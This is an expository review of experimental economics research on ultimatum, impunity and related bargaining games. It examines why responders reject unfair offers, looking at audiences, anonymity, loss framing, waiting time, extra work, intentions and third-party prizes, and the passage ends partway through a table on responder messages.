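In 1995 Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick used this game to compare two explanations for behaviour in the ultimatum game. Responders might want to punish unfair proposers, or players might act fairly because an experimenter is watching. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the design. Each treatment had ten proposers and ten responders. They played ten rounds, with $4 at stake and a new partner in each, and received their earnings from every round.

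The proposer chose between an even split and one unequal split. Over the first five rounds, the unequal split gave the responder $1.80, $1.40, $1.00, $0.60 and $0.20, in that order, and the last five rounds repeated the sequence. In equilibrium, the proposer chooses the unequal split and the responder accepts it.

| Treatment | Proposer's loss if the responder refuses the unequal split | Could the experimenter observe individual choices? | Equilibrium play in the last five rounds |
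|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | his whole share | yes | 30% |
| Anonymous ultimatum | his whole share | no | 46% |
| Impunity | nothing | yes | 100% |

The 70 per cent of games that departed from equilibrium include those in which the proposer chose the even split, as well as those in which the responder refused the offer. The 100 per cent means that in all 50 impunity games of the last five rounds, the proposer chose the unequal split and the responder accepted it, even when it gave her 20 cents out of $4. Proposers chose the unequal split almost every time over the whole session, so play was close to the equilibrium even before the last five rounds.

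Anonymity raised equilibrium play by only 16 percentage points, or eight games in 50, an increase that could be due to chance. Removing the responder's power to punish raised it by 70 points. Bolton and Zwick concluded that the desire to punish explained the ultimatum results much better than the experimenter's presence did.

The proposers' behaviour is weaker evidence for the equilibrium than it looks, partly because they had only two options. In a later dictator experiment, Bolton and colleagues found that 56 per cent of dictators gave nothing when they could choose among six divisions of $10, but 93 per cent gave nothing when the only alternative was to give half. Many people who would have given a little chose to give nothing rather than $5.

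The unequal split was also the safer choice for proposers, because in this version a responder who refused an even split left both players with nothing. *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games* reports a replication in which almost nobody refused an even split, but proposers acted as if many would. Neither problem affects the evidence about responders, who could have refused the unequal offers but did not.

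### Refusals that the proposer never learns about

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) got a very different result in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*. They compared the ultimatum game with the impunity game and a private impunity game, in which the proposer never learns whether the responder refused. In the private version, the responder can't punish the proposer or show him anger by refusing.

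Responders refused 60 to 70 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 30 to 40 per cent in the impunity game. The rate in the private version of the impunity game was similar to that in the ordinary version. The pattern held across three studies, which used the strategy method, a single game and a series of games with different partners.

But the experimenters might still have known what each responder did. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) point out in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* that in two of the studies, the experimenter who collected a responder's sealed envelope also returned it, possibly with money inside. In the third, a computer recorded each person's choices. Responders might therefore have rejected offers so they wouldn't look weak or greedy to the experimenters.

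Ma and colleagues repeated the two impunity games with 427 students in Hefei, China, using a procedure that could hide the choice from everyone. Each student drew an envelope containing the rules, an offer from a pie of 10 yuan, and that amount in cash. The student took it into a cubicle and either pocketed the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. In half of the conditions, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The table shows how many students refused an offer of 2 yuan.

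| | Proposer would learn of the refusal | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 58 of 98 (59%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Nobody watching | 41 of 78 (53%) | 26 of 83 (31%) |

More than half of the students refused the money when they had one audience, and a second audience made little difference. When nobody could know their choice, the rate fell to 31 per cent. Concern about what others would think therefore seems to explain many of the refusals, but not all of them.

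Ma and colleagues tested that 31 per cent against zero, but the baseline should be higher because some people refuse any offer through confusion or carelessness. The students also marked on a sheet, without payment, which of nine offers they would refuse. In the fully private condition, 36 per cent said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, 8 per cent would refuse an even split, and 26 per cent would refuse 9 yuan. If the refusals of an even split indicate the amount of noise, most refusals of 2 yuan were deliberate. The refusals of 9 yuan are harder to dismiss as noise, but the students gave up no money by making them, and neither self-interest nor ordinary inequity aversion predicts them.

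### Why the experiments disagree

Several later experiments help narrow down the reasons for the disagreement. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) scanned the brains of 15 students in Japan as they played ten impunity games. In *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2015) scanned 32 people in China as they switched between the ultimatum and impunity games. Both teams fixed the offers in advance but presented them as other people's decisions.

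Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, instead used real proposers and responders in a laboratory in Utrecht. Each pair played either the ultimatum or the impunity game. Only the responder knew which, so the proposer could not make more unequal offers in the impunity game, where a rejection would not reduce his earnings. He chose between an even split and keeping 80 per cent. Proposers learned only their total earnings at the end, which made the impunity game private.

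| Experiment | Source of the offers | Impunity games per responder | Unequal offers refused, ultimatum | Unequal offers refused, impunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Zwick | real proposers | 10 | not comparable | none in the last five rounds |
| Takagishi and colleagues | fixed in advance | 10 | not tested | 45% |
| Cheng and colleagues | fixed in advance | 36 | 63% | 43% |
| Ma and colleagues | fixed in advance | 1 | not tested | 31–59% |
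| Buskens and colleagues | real proposers | 24 | 33% | 6.5% |

The rates are for somewhat different offers. Cheng and colleagues, for example, counted an offer of 40 per cent as unfair, while unfair offers in Utrecht were always 20 per cent.

Repetition does not explain the disagreement between the experiments. Bolton and Zwick's responders had ten rounds to learn that refusing achieved nothing, but responders in the Chinese scanner experiment played 36 impunity games and still refused about 10 of the 24 unfair offers.

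The size of the stakes does not explain the difference any better. Bolton and Zwick's responders accepted offers as low as 20 cents, while many of Yamagishi's refused 200 yen, or about $2. Some later experiments paid for only a few games, which made refusals cheaper than they appeared. Takagishi and colleagues paid for two games in ten, so turning down 200 yen cost 40 yen on average. That is about 40 cents, still more than the 20 cents that Bolton and Zwick's responders accepted.

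Buskens and colleagues suggest that refusal rates might depend on how the offers arose. When every proposer in an impunity game makes unequal offers, responders come to expect them and may stop taking offence. This cannot happen in the same way if the experimenter fixes the offers. But in Utrecht, unequal offers were about equally common in both games and responders still rarely refused them in the impunity game, so low expectations are not necessary for a low refusal rate.

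Wording could also have contributed to the difference, as Yamagishi and colleagues proposed, because Bolton and Zwick's players chose among boxes showing payments and never had to "accept" or "reject" anything. However, Buskens and colleagues used both words and found few refusals.

The refusal rates in the table correspond more closely to whether the proposers were real. Refusals were rare in the two experiments with real proposers and common in the three without them. It is less clear why this should matter. A responder who suspected that no proposer existed would have nobody to resent but would still lose the same money by refusing, so suspicion should make her accept more often. She might instead treat the offer as a question about what a self-respecting person would do, and give up a small sum by rejecting it.

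Even with real proposers, however, refusals are not always rare. In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (2025), Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara matched American participants online to divide 10 cents. In their first experiment, with 1,542 people, the average minimum acceptable offer was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 cents in the private impunity game. About a third of responders in the private game set their minimum at exactly half, although this could only lose them money. The small stakes and the strategy method may both have encouraged refusals.

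Country may also explain the difference, because the laboratory experiments with many refusals were in Japan and China, and those with few were in the United States and the Netherlands. But the teams also used different procedures, so these results cannot isolate the effect of country.

In every experiment that measured responses to both games, responders were more willing to refuse offers in the ultimatum game than in the game where refusing leaves the proposer's payoff unchanged. This is strong evidence that rejections are not merely mistakes. Many responders refuse because doing so costs the proposer money.

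The experiments differ in how often responders reject offers when the proposer loses nothing. The rejection rate in this impunity game is about two thirds of the ultimatum game rate in the Chinese scanner experiment, about half in the 2009 Japanese experiments, and a fifth in Utrecht.

### Standards, anger and audiences

Yamagishi and colleagues explain the remaining refusals by treating emotion as a commitment device. Anger or disgust leads responders to ignore the immediate consequences and act consistently, which over time earns them a reputation for not accepting bad treatment. They refuse even in private because they do not recalculate the benefits each time.

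If emotion made responders ignore consequences altogether, they would refuse as often in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game. In the 2009 experiments, they refused about half as often in the impunity game, so this kind of commitment can account for only some of the ultimatum rejections.

The experiment by Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara suggests that personal standards can matter without much anger. In a second study, with a pie of 10 pence, they asked some participants to decide according to what they thought was morally right. This instruction raised the average minimum acceptable offer in the private impunity game from 3.39 to 4.23 pence but left it almost unchanged in the ultimatum game, at about 4 pence. People asked to act morally apparently thought they should turn down a low offer even though refusing would affect nobody else. But they may also have been giving the answer they thought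 the researchers wanted.

If responders reject offers to show anger, they should do so less often when the proposer will not find out. Yamagishi and colleagues found no such difference, but in Hefei the rejection rate fell from 53 to 31 per cent when no experimenter was watching either. In the ultimatum game itself, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) found that rejections were common when proposers did not learn of them and more common when they did. They suggested that responders were also trying to build a reputation for toughness as a group. Responders may have less need to reject an offer if they can show anger in another way, such as by sending the proposer a message.

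Anger alone does not seem to be enough to make responders reject unequal offers. Responders in Utrecht reported more anger about such offers in the impunity game, where they almost always accepted, than in the ultimatum game, where they refused a third. Buskens and colleagues also measured activity in the muscle used for frowning, and it did not predict who would refuse in the ultimatum game. Responders reported their anger after all 48 games, so their answers may partly reflect frustration at having been unable to punish.

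The brain scans are weaker evidence for anger. Takagishi and colleagues found that the right anterior insula, which is active during disgust and anger, responded more strongly when people refused unfair offers. But it also responds to pain, so its activity cannot show which feeling a responder had, or whether the feeling caused the refusal.

The fully private refusals in Hefei are the best evidence that some people will give up money to uphold a standard when no one else will know. But the students there faced invented proposers and gave up only 2 yuan. The more realistic Utrecht experiment suggests that few people, at least among Dutch students, do this with real proposers.

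### Refusing and cooperating

Some theorists of human cooperation see rejections in the ultimatum game as evidence of strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward fair treatment and punish unfair treatment even when doing so leaves one worse off. If rewarding and punishing come from the same preference for fairness, people who reject low offers should also cooperate more when others treat them well.

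Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, had the same people play the ultimatum game and several others. Participants could give money away in the dictator game, return money to someone who had trusted them with it in the trust game, and cooperate at their own expense in the prisoner's dilemma. None of these behaviours correlated with refusing unfair ultimatum offers. Participants' answers to questions afterwards suggested that they refused such offers to avoid being put in an inferior position.

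This result counts against strong reciprocity more than against Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which a person with a high α and a β of zero refuses low offers without being generous.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that people who had been extraordinarily altruistic outside the laboratory did not refuse unfair offers more often than a comparison group. One questionnaire measure of altruism did predict refusals, but the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on it than the comparison group.

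The Utrecht results suggest the opposite. A separate test classed some responders as prosocial and others as individualistic, based on how they divided money with others. The prosocial responders refused 46 per cent of unequal ultimatum offers, and the individualistic responders refused 27 per cent. They took the test after the 48 games, so the games may have influenced their answers.

Rejection and generosity could also be uncorrelated because there are two kinds of responder. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara cite several studies in which some people rejected offers out of spite, wanting to be better off than the proposer. If fair-minded people reject offers because they want to punish unfairness, and spiteful people because they don't want to be behind, rejections may be unrelated to generosity overall, even if fairness motivates many of them.

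## Rejections that leave the responder worse off than before the offer

A responder who refuses $2 in the classic game gives up a gain and ends up with nothing, which is what she had before the offer. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) point out in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* that such a refusal only preserves the status quo. She might find it harder to refuse if doing so left her poorer than when she started.

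An experimenter can make rejection leave the responder worse off than before the offer by giving her money at the start. Suppose each player first receives $10, and the two must then divide a loss of $10. The proposer suggests that he lose $2 and she lose $8. If she accepts, he ends up with $8 and she with $2. If she refuses, each loses the full $10. These final sums are the same as for an offer of $2 in the classic game, so refusing still costs her $2 and him $8. The difference is that when she refuses, she now loses $10 she already had.

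Alternatively, the experimenter can impose a real added loss for rejecting, so that a responder who rejects ends up with less than if she had accepted an offer of nothing. Only such a loss raises the cost of rejecting.

### Dividing a loss instead of a gain

In *Gain and Loss Ultimatums* (2005), Buchan, Croson and colleagues had each participant bargain over both gains and losses, first in the United States and then in the United States, China and Japan. Proposers offered more and responders demanded more when dividing losses.

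Loss aversion suggests that responders should have demanded less, because refusing brings the largest loss possible in the game. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Buchan and colleagues suggest that unfairness also hurts more when people divide losses, and that this effect outweighs loss aversion.

Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, add both effects to Fehr and Schmidt's model. They multiply the responder's own loss by θ and her dislike of inequality by ρ, where both numbers are at least 1. If an offer is the share of the $10 that she would have left, her minimum acceptable offer is

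α/(θ/ρ + 2α).

When θ and ρ are equal, the minimum is the same as in the classic game, which is 33 per cent if α is 1. With that α, the minimum falls to 25 per cent if only her own losses count double and rises to 40 per cent if only inequality does. The model therefore allows a change in either direction, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

Cochard and Flage pooled the existing experiments. In 16 comparisons between a loss version and a gain version of the same ultimatum game, responders demanded more in the loss version, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. The results were consistent across comparisons. Proposers also offered more in the loss version, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance.

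Responders rejected 31 per cent of offers in the loss experiments, even though proposers left them 48 per cent of the pie on average. That is about twice the 16 per cent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found for the ordinary game. But the two rates come from different experiments, so the comparisons within single experiments are better evidence.

Some results conflict with these findings. Schosser and Vogt (2015), in *When proposers demand less without need*, found that responders expected no more when dividing losses than when dividing gains. Proposers still offered more over losses, so the players reached agreement more often. Outside the ultimatum game, Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez (2024), in *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses*, found that people were more selfish when redistributing losses, which makes it harder to attribute the higher offers to a general reluctance to harm others.

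Participants may also not feel they are losing anything when an experimenter hands them $10 and takes it back a few minutes later. Some experimenters therefore pay participants weeks in advance, so that they come to think of the money as their own. Others have them divide time spent waiting, or electric shocks. Cochard and Flage found that the kind of loss did not significantly affect the share that proposers imposed or responders accepted.

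Describing a refusal as a loss doesn't seem to deter responders, and on average it makes them more demanding. But refusing costs the same whether or not it is described as a loss, so these experiments cannot show what responders would do if it cost them more.

### Dividing an hour of waiting

Berger, Rauhut and colleagues (2010) had players divide waiting time instead of money in *Bargaining over time in ultimatum game experiments*, because they suspected that people share money generously when an experimenter has just given it to them. They recruited 84 students in Munich, formed 42 pairs, and promised each student a fixed payment of 15 euros. Before collecting it, each pair had to divide 60 minutes of waiting. The proposer cut a 30-centimetre strip of paper in two, with each half centimetre standing for a minute. The responder could accept her piece or refuse it. If she refused, both players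 waited the full hour. Players waited behind screens with a clock and none of their belongings.

If the responder refuses, both players get the worst possible outcome, as in the classic game. The pie is in effect the 60 minutes of waiting that they avoid between them by agreeing. If she accepts a wait of 40 minutes, she saves 20 minutes and the proposer saves 40, so she gets a third of the pie.

In the experiment by Berger and colleagues, the most common offer was an even split of the waiting time, and no proposer asked a responder to wait more than 40 minutes. They had expected proposers to impose nearly all the waiting on responders, and responders to accept it. In each of three treatments with different degrees of anonymity, one proposer offered to wait longer than the responder. Only one responder refused an offer. She had been asked to wait 40 minutes, the most uneven offer in the experiment,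 and her refusal added 20 minutes to her own wait and 40 to the proposer's.

Responders refused only one offer in 42 games, but almost all the offers were close to even, which gave them little reason to refuse. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that people don't reject offers when doing so would lose them time. We can learn much more from the experiment about proposers than about what responders would do with a low offer.

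Doll, Seebauer and Tonn (2017), in *Bargaining over waiting time in gain and loss framed ultimatum games*, dealt with this problem by asking responders for the longest wait they would accept. All 278 students in their Nuremberg sample had signed up for a 75-minute experiment. In some sessions, the researchers then told them that it would last at most 75 minutes, so that a short wait would seem like a gain. In others, they said it would last at least 15 minutes, so that any wait would seem like a loss. As in Munich, a refusal meant that both players waited the full hour.

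When students could go home after their wait, responders accepted waits of up to 38.5 minutes on average in the gain version and 34.4 minutes in the loss version. The smallest time saving they would accept was therefore 36 per cent of the hour in the gain version and 43 per cent in the loss version. When students had to stay in the laboratory but could use their phones or read, the difference was only about a minute and could easily be chance. Proposers asked responders to wait 30 to 32 minutes on average in every version.

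Doll and colleagues explain the responders' behaviour by a greater willingness to take risks when facing losses, which prospect theory predicts. This explanation doesn't fit the game very well. Stating a lower maximum can never shorten a responder's wait and can only turn a shorter wait into a full hour, so a taste for risk gives her no reason to do it. She more likely objects to waiting longer than the proposer does, and objects more strongly when she had hoped to leave early.

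### Twice the work after a refusal

Few if any ultimatum experiments charge responders an explicit fee for refusing. A fee the responder pays before seeing the offer has a different effect, because she loses the money whatever she decides. The nearest thing to a fee for refusing is in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014), which reports an online experiment where a refusal doubled the work the two players had to do.

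The participants were students at ETH Zürich, who worked from home for 17 Swiss francs each. Each pair had to solve 300 simple additions, and the proposer suggested how to divide them, taking between 30 and 270 himself. If the responder accepted, they did the work as proposed. If she refused, they had to solve 600 additions, which the experimenters divided by one of three rules. An equal share of the work took roughly 15 to 30 minutes. The participants were anonymous to each other and to the experimenters.

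Let p be the number of sums that the proposer offers to do, which leaves 300 − p for the responder. The rules for a refusal were as follows:

| Treatment | Proposer does | Responder does | Effect of refusing on the responder | Effect on the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proposer | p + 330 | 270 − p | 30 fewer | 330 more |
| Weak responder | p + 240 | 360 − p | 60 more | 240 more |
| Balanced | 630 − p | p − 30 | depends on p | 90 to 570 more |

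The next table applies these rules to five offers. Each cell gives the proposer's sums first and the responder's second.

| If she accepts | If she refuses: weak proposer | If she refuses: weak responder | If she refuses: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 270 | 360 and 240 | 270 and 330 | 600 and 0 |
| 90 and 210 | 420 and 180 | 330 and 270 | 540 and 60 |
| 150 and 150 | 480 and 120 | 390 and 210 | 480 and 120 |
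| 180 and 120 | 510 and 90 | 420 and 180 | 450 and 150 |
| 270 and 30 | 600 and 0 | 510 and 90 | 360 and 240 |

Only the weak-responder treatment makes every refusal leave the responder with more work than accepting would. Suppose the proposer offers to do 30 sums and leaves her 270, nine tenths of the work. If she refuses, she has to do 330, more than the whole original job, and the proposer has to do 270. Refusing adds 60 sums to her work and 240 to his, so the price of punishment is 0.25.

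If she wants only to do as little work as possible, she accepts any offer, including this one, so a proposer with the same aim offers to do 30 sums. An inequity-averse responder might refuse, because refusing reduces the gap between their workloads from 240 sums to 60. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she refuses if her α is above one third, as it is for 70 per cent of the population they assumed. The same proportion would refuse a 20 per cent offer in the classic game.

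In this treatment, refusing costs the responder 60 sums whatever the offer, and the price of punishment is always 0.25, whereas in the classic game a better offer costs more to refuse. So if responders in this treatment refuse uneven splits and accept even ones, the cost of refusing cannot be the reason.

In the weak-proposer treatment, if the responder refuses, she does 30 fewer sums and the proposer does 330 more. A responder who cares only about how much work she does herself therefore refuses every offer, even one in which the proposer would do most of the work for her.

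Despite its name, the balanced treatment gives the responder less work if she refuses an even split (120 sums) than if she accepts it (150 sums). She saves work by accepting only if the proposer offers to do more than 165 sums.

Both players stayed to the end in 98 games. The table shows the offers and acceptance that Ciampaglia and colleagues report for each treatment. Each offer is given as the share of the 300 sums that the proposer would do himself.

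| Treatment | Games | Offers below 20 per cent | Offers from 30 to 50 per cent | Offers with the most reliably high acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proposer | 38 | 2 | 6 | even split |
| Weak responder | 30 | 5 | 1 | even split |
| Balanced | 30 | almost none below 40 per cent | not stated separately | 60 to 70 per cent |

The last column shows the offer whose acceptance rate had the highest lower confidence limit. This criterion favours offers that were both common and often accepted.

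Ciampaglia and colleagues found that proposers offered to do significantly less work in the weak-responder and weak-proposer treatments than in the balanced one, after adjusting for factors such as the weather and how long the proposer took to decide. Self-interest predicts this pattern. A proposer in the balanced treatment has to do more than half of the work to make accepting worthwhile for the responder, while in the weak-responder treatment he can leave nearly all of it to her. But only five of the 30 proposers in the weak-responder treatment offered to do less than a fifth, so most offers were well above the subgame-perfect one.

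The differences between the two unequal treatments are weak evidence on their own. The difference between five low offers in 30 games and two in 38 could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in offers from 30 to 50 per cent.

In the weak-responder treatment, responders were still least likely to refuse an even split, although refusing it gave them no more extra sums than refusing an offer to do a tenth of the work. This suggests that fairness still mattered when refusing meant extra work. In the weak-proposer treatment, some responders apparently accepted an even split although refusing it would have saved them 30 sums. They may have been reluctant to impose 330 extra sums on someone who had treated them fairly.

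In most earlier experiments, responders rarely accepted offers of less than 30 per cent. Ciampaglia and colleagues report unusually high acceptance of offers between 20 and 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at 36 per cent. This figure combines all three treatments, including those in which refusing a low offer saved the responder work, so it doesn't show whether responders accepted low offers because refusing meant extra work. There were so few low offers that separate rates for each treatment would be too imprecise to tell us much. Even if responders had accepted all five of the lowest offers in the weak-responder treatment, the true acceptance rate could plausibly have been below 50 per cent.

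Three proposers offered to do 270 of the 300 sums, and some responders in the balanced treatment refused. Refusing raised the responder's workload from 30 sums to 240 and the proposer's from 270 to 360. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest inequality aversion as the reason, because refusing reduces the gap from 240 sums to 120. But in Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder would need a β of more than 1.75 to refuse, and they assume that β is below 1. She may have misunderstood a complicated rule.

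The experiment has two other limits as a test of costly rejection. Participants who faced too much work could close the browser and give up the 17 francs, so rejecting an offer could never leave them worse off than quitting. Five people quit after their game had started, though none was in the weak-responder treatment. The added loss was also small, since 60 simple sums take only a few minutes.

Ciampaglia and colleagues also compared each game with what selfish or fair-minded players would do. In 31 per cent of the games they could classify, the play fitted two fair-minded players who judged each other correctly, while 28 per cent fitted none of their predictions. At the end, participants could donate part of their pay to the Red Cross, and the treatment did not significantly affect how much they gave. But proposers who seemed selfish in the game donated more than those who seemed fair-minded.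 How these people played may therefore be a poor guide to their generosity, especially as only 13 participants counted as selfish.

### An option to destroy both players' earnings

Heinicke and colleagues found a larger loss in an experiment that used free bargaining instead of an ultimatum game. Two players had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens online. Either could send a proposal at any time, replace it with another, or accept the other player's latest proposal. They could choose any division except an exact even split. If they failed to agree, each received a fallback payment of 30 to 60 tokens, which both players knew in advance.

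In one treatment, after a failed negotiation, player B could either take the ordinary fallback payment or press a red button that left player A with nothing and B with 9 tokens. Heinicke and colleagues call this the nuclear option. Participants played 11 rounds with different fallback payments and usually different partners, and A did not learn until the end of the experiment whether B had pressed the button. B therefore could not gain from pressing it, either immediately or by building a reputation.

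Of the players who had the option to destroy the earnings, 85 per cent never used it, and fewer than 3 per cent used it more than twice. They destroyed the earnings in under 3 per cent of all rounds, but this figure understates how willing they were to do so, because most rounds ended in agreement. When negotiations failed, they destroyed the earnings about one time in ten.

More than a tenth of responders might refuse a low offer in an ultimatum game with a large added loss. A responder in that game can't refuse without bearing the loss, whereas player B could refuse every proposal, collect at least 30 tokens, and only then decide whether to pay extra to hurt player A. People who had already turned down an unfair deal may have felt less need to punish. On the other hand, the experimenters paid for only one of the 11 rounds, so using the option cost B much less on average than its face value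 in tokens.

Players with the option used it more often when A's fallback payment was high and when their own was low. The table shows what B gave up and what A lost in four of the 11 cases.

| A's fallback | B's fallback | B gives up | A loses | Price of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 51 | 30 | 1.70 |
| 60 | 60 | 51 | 60 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 30 | 21 | 60 | 0.35 |

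After a failed negotiation, players were fairly likely to use the option in the last case, where the price was lowest, and rarely used it in the first, where the price was highest. We would expect this if people buy less punishment when it costs more. But B is also furthest behind A in the last case, so envy would produce the same pattern.

Inequity aversion cannot explain every use of the option. If both players have a fallback of 30, they are already level, and B would give up 21 tokens only to move ahead, yet some players did this. When Heinicke and colleagues asked those who had used the option for their main reason, 29 per cent said retaliation, 26 per cent curiosity and 22 per cent anger. Only 12 per cent said they wanted to earn more than the other player. The answers citing curiosity suggest that a rare choice in an experiment may have little to do with strong feelings.

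Other players expected B to use the option more often than B did. Before bargaining began, they predicted on average that B would use it in about 17 per cent of failed negotiations. In a second version, B first had to activate the option and could do so during the bargaining, where A would see it. The average prediction in that version was about 24 per cent, although the actual rate was much the same as in the simpler version. A learned nothing about B's choices until the end, so experience could not correct these expectations.

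If both players wanted only money and knew this about each other, the option would have no effect, because B's threat to use it would not be credible. In practice, the option changed which negotiations ended in agreement. The table shows the agreement rate with the option minus the rate without it, in percentage points.

| Effect of an agreement on joint earnings | Option available | Option that B had to activate |
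|---|---|---|
| Raises them | −1 | −2 |
| Leaves them unchanged | +14 | +20 |
| Lowers them | +10 | +24 |

The changes in the first row were not significant, and the 10-point increase in the last row narrowly missed significance. Players therefore did not get better at reaching useful deals. They agreed more often when the two fallback payments added up to at least 100 tokens and a deal brought no joint gain. The likely reason is fear of the option, because player A often had a good fallback payment in these cases and could lose all of it.

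Visible threats also seem to have raised A's offers. B tended to activate the option after poor proposals, and A's offers then rose by about 8 tokens. Some of that increase would have happened anyway as time ran out, but offers after activation were higher than those made at the same point in negotiations where B activated the option later.

B gained little from these concessions. B players who reached an agreement earned somewhat more than those without the option, but B's average earnings over all rounds did not rise significantly. Joint earnings fell by just over 3 per cent when the option was available and by 3.7 per cent when B had to activate it, and player A bore most of the loss.

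## Rejection at a fixed cost under different circumstances

A responder who rejects $2 from a $10 pie gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. These amounts don't depend on whether the proposer could have offered more, whether he chose the offer himself, or whether the responder can tell him what she thinks of it. If the cost of rejecting were all that mattered, none of these circumstances would change how often responders reject offers.

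### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used the mini-ultimatum game. The proposer could always keep 8 and offer 2, but his alternative to that split varied. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, report three of the rejection rates below. The 27 per cent figure comes from Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*.

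| Proposer's alternative to keeping 8 and offering 2 | Responders who refused the 2 |
|---|---|
| keep 5, offer 5 | 44.4% |
| keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| none | 18% |
| keep 10, offer 0 | 8.9% |

In every version, rejecting the offer cost the responder 0.25 for each unit of money the proposer lost. Yet responders rejected it five times as often when the proposer could have split the money evenly as when the proposer could have kept it all.

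Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same rejection rate in every version, because a split the proposer didn't choose doesn't affect the responder's utility. In the population they assumed, that rate is 70 per cent.

A responder who punishes only bad intentions wouldn't behave this way either. When the proposer had no alternative, offering 2 revealed nothing about his intentions, but 18 per cent of responders still refused, presumably because they disliked the outcome itself. When he could have kept all 10, offering 2 was the generous choice, and only half as many refused. In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues conclude that the results fit models that combine intentions with a concern for the distribution of money, but not models with only one of the two.

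When the alternative was to keep 2 and offer 8, the proposer could avoid taking the larger share only by accepting the smaller one, and many responders seem to have excused him for taking the larger. Proposers chose to keep 8 in 73 per cent of these games, compared with 31 per cent when they could split the money evenly. At the observed rejection rates, proposing to keep 8 earned them an average of 5.84 when the alternative was to keep 2, far more than that alternative offered. It earned them only 4.45 when an even split was available, less than the 5 they would get from an accepted even split.

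How much responders weigh outcomes against intentions may change with age. In Sutter's *Outcomes versus intentions*, children and teenagers also reacted to the proposer's intentions, but they rejected unequal offers much more often than university students did.

In 1995 Sally Blount removed the proposer's intention in another way, by letting chance determine some of the offers. According to Aina and colleagues, responders refused more often when a person had chosen the division than when a random procedure had. In both cases a refusal takes the same amount from the other player, so inequity aversion again predicts no difference. This test differs from a game without alternatives because chance could have produced a better offer, so responders could be disappointed even though they had no one to blame.

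### Refusals that give money to a third person

Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, varied how a refusal affected inequality without changing what it cost the responder. A proposer divided $15 among himself and two other players, one of whom was then chosen at random to accept or refuse. If she refused, she and the proposer got nothing, but the third player received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session.

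Suppose the proposer keeps $9 and offers $3 to each of the others. Refusing costs the responder $3 and the proposer $9, whatever the prize. With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's model halves the weight on each comparison. Accepting leaves the responder $6 behind the proposer, for a utility of 3 − ½α × 6. Refusing leaves her behind the third player by the amount of the prize, for a utility of −½α × prize. She therefore refuses only if her α is above 1 when there is no prize, and above 2 when the prize is $3. When the prize is $12, refusing leaves her both poorer and further behind, so she should accept whatever her α is. Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts that any positive prize will end rejections, because refusing would reduce her share of a positive total to zero.

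| Prize | α needed to refuse $3 | Offers of about $3 refused | All offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | above 1 | 7 of 15 (47%) | 41 of 200 (21%) |
| $1 | above 1.2 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| $3 | above 2 | 7 of 31 (23%) | 33 of 180 (18%) |
| $12 | no α is high enough | 15 of 53 (28%) | 43 of 200 (22%) |

With the $12 prize, refusing would have left the responder further behind in 193 of the 200 cases, and responders still refused 39 of those offers. Some responders in the impunity game also refused when refusing only increased inequality, but here it also punished the proposer.

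The prizes may have had some effect. Responders refused offers of about $3 less often when there was a prize, although only 15 such offers came from the session without one. Kagel and Wolfe's estimates, which adjust for the size of the offer, suggest that responders accepted slightly more often when there was a prize, but the effect was smallest for the $12 prize, although both models predict the largest effect there. The estimates are also imprecise because the 680 decisions came from only 78 responders.

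A generous responder might have refused to give the third player $12, and this generosity could have hidden some inequity aversion. In Kagel and Wolfe's other treatment, the third player lost $10 if the responder refused, so generosity towards that player was a reason to accept. Responders refused 14 per cent of offers, which was not significantly different from the other sessions after controlling for the size of the offers. This makes it less likely that generosity hid inequity aversion, but the session had only 21 participants.

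Kagel and Wolfe offer two explanations for the results. Responders may compare themselves only with the proposer and ignore the third player, which would make the results consistent with the inequity-aversion models. But researchers would then have to decide separately for each game whom people compare themselves with, and the models would predict much less. Alternatively, responders may care about inequality mainly when someone has caused it on purpose, as the proposer did by choosing to keep $9. The third player did nothing to earn the $12.

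### Messages to the proposer

In Xiao and Houser's *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, 62 pairs of American students played an ordinary ultimatum game for $20. Another 86 pairs played a version in which the responder could send the proposer a written message along with her decision. Each pair played once and anonymously, so the responder could not use the message to get a better offer.

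| Offer | Refused without messages | Refused with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
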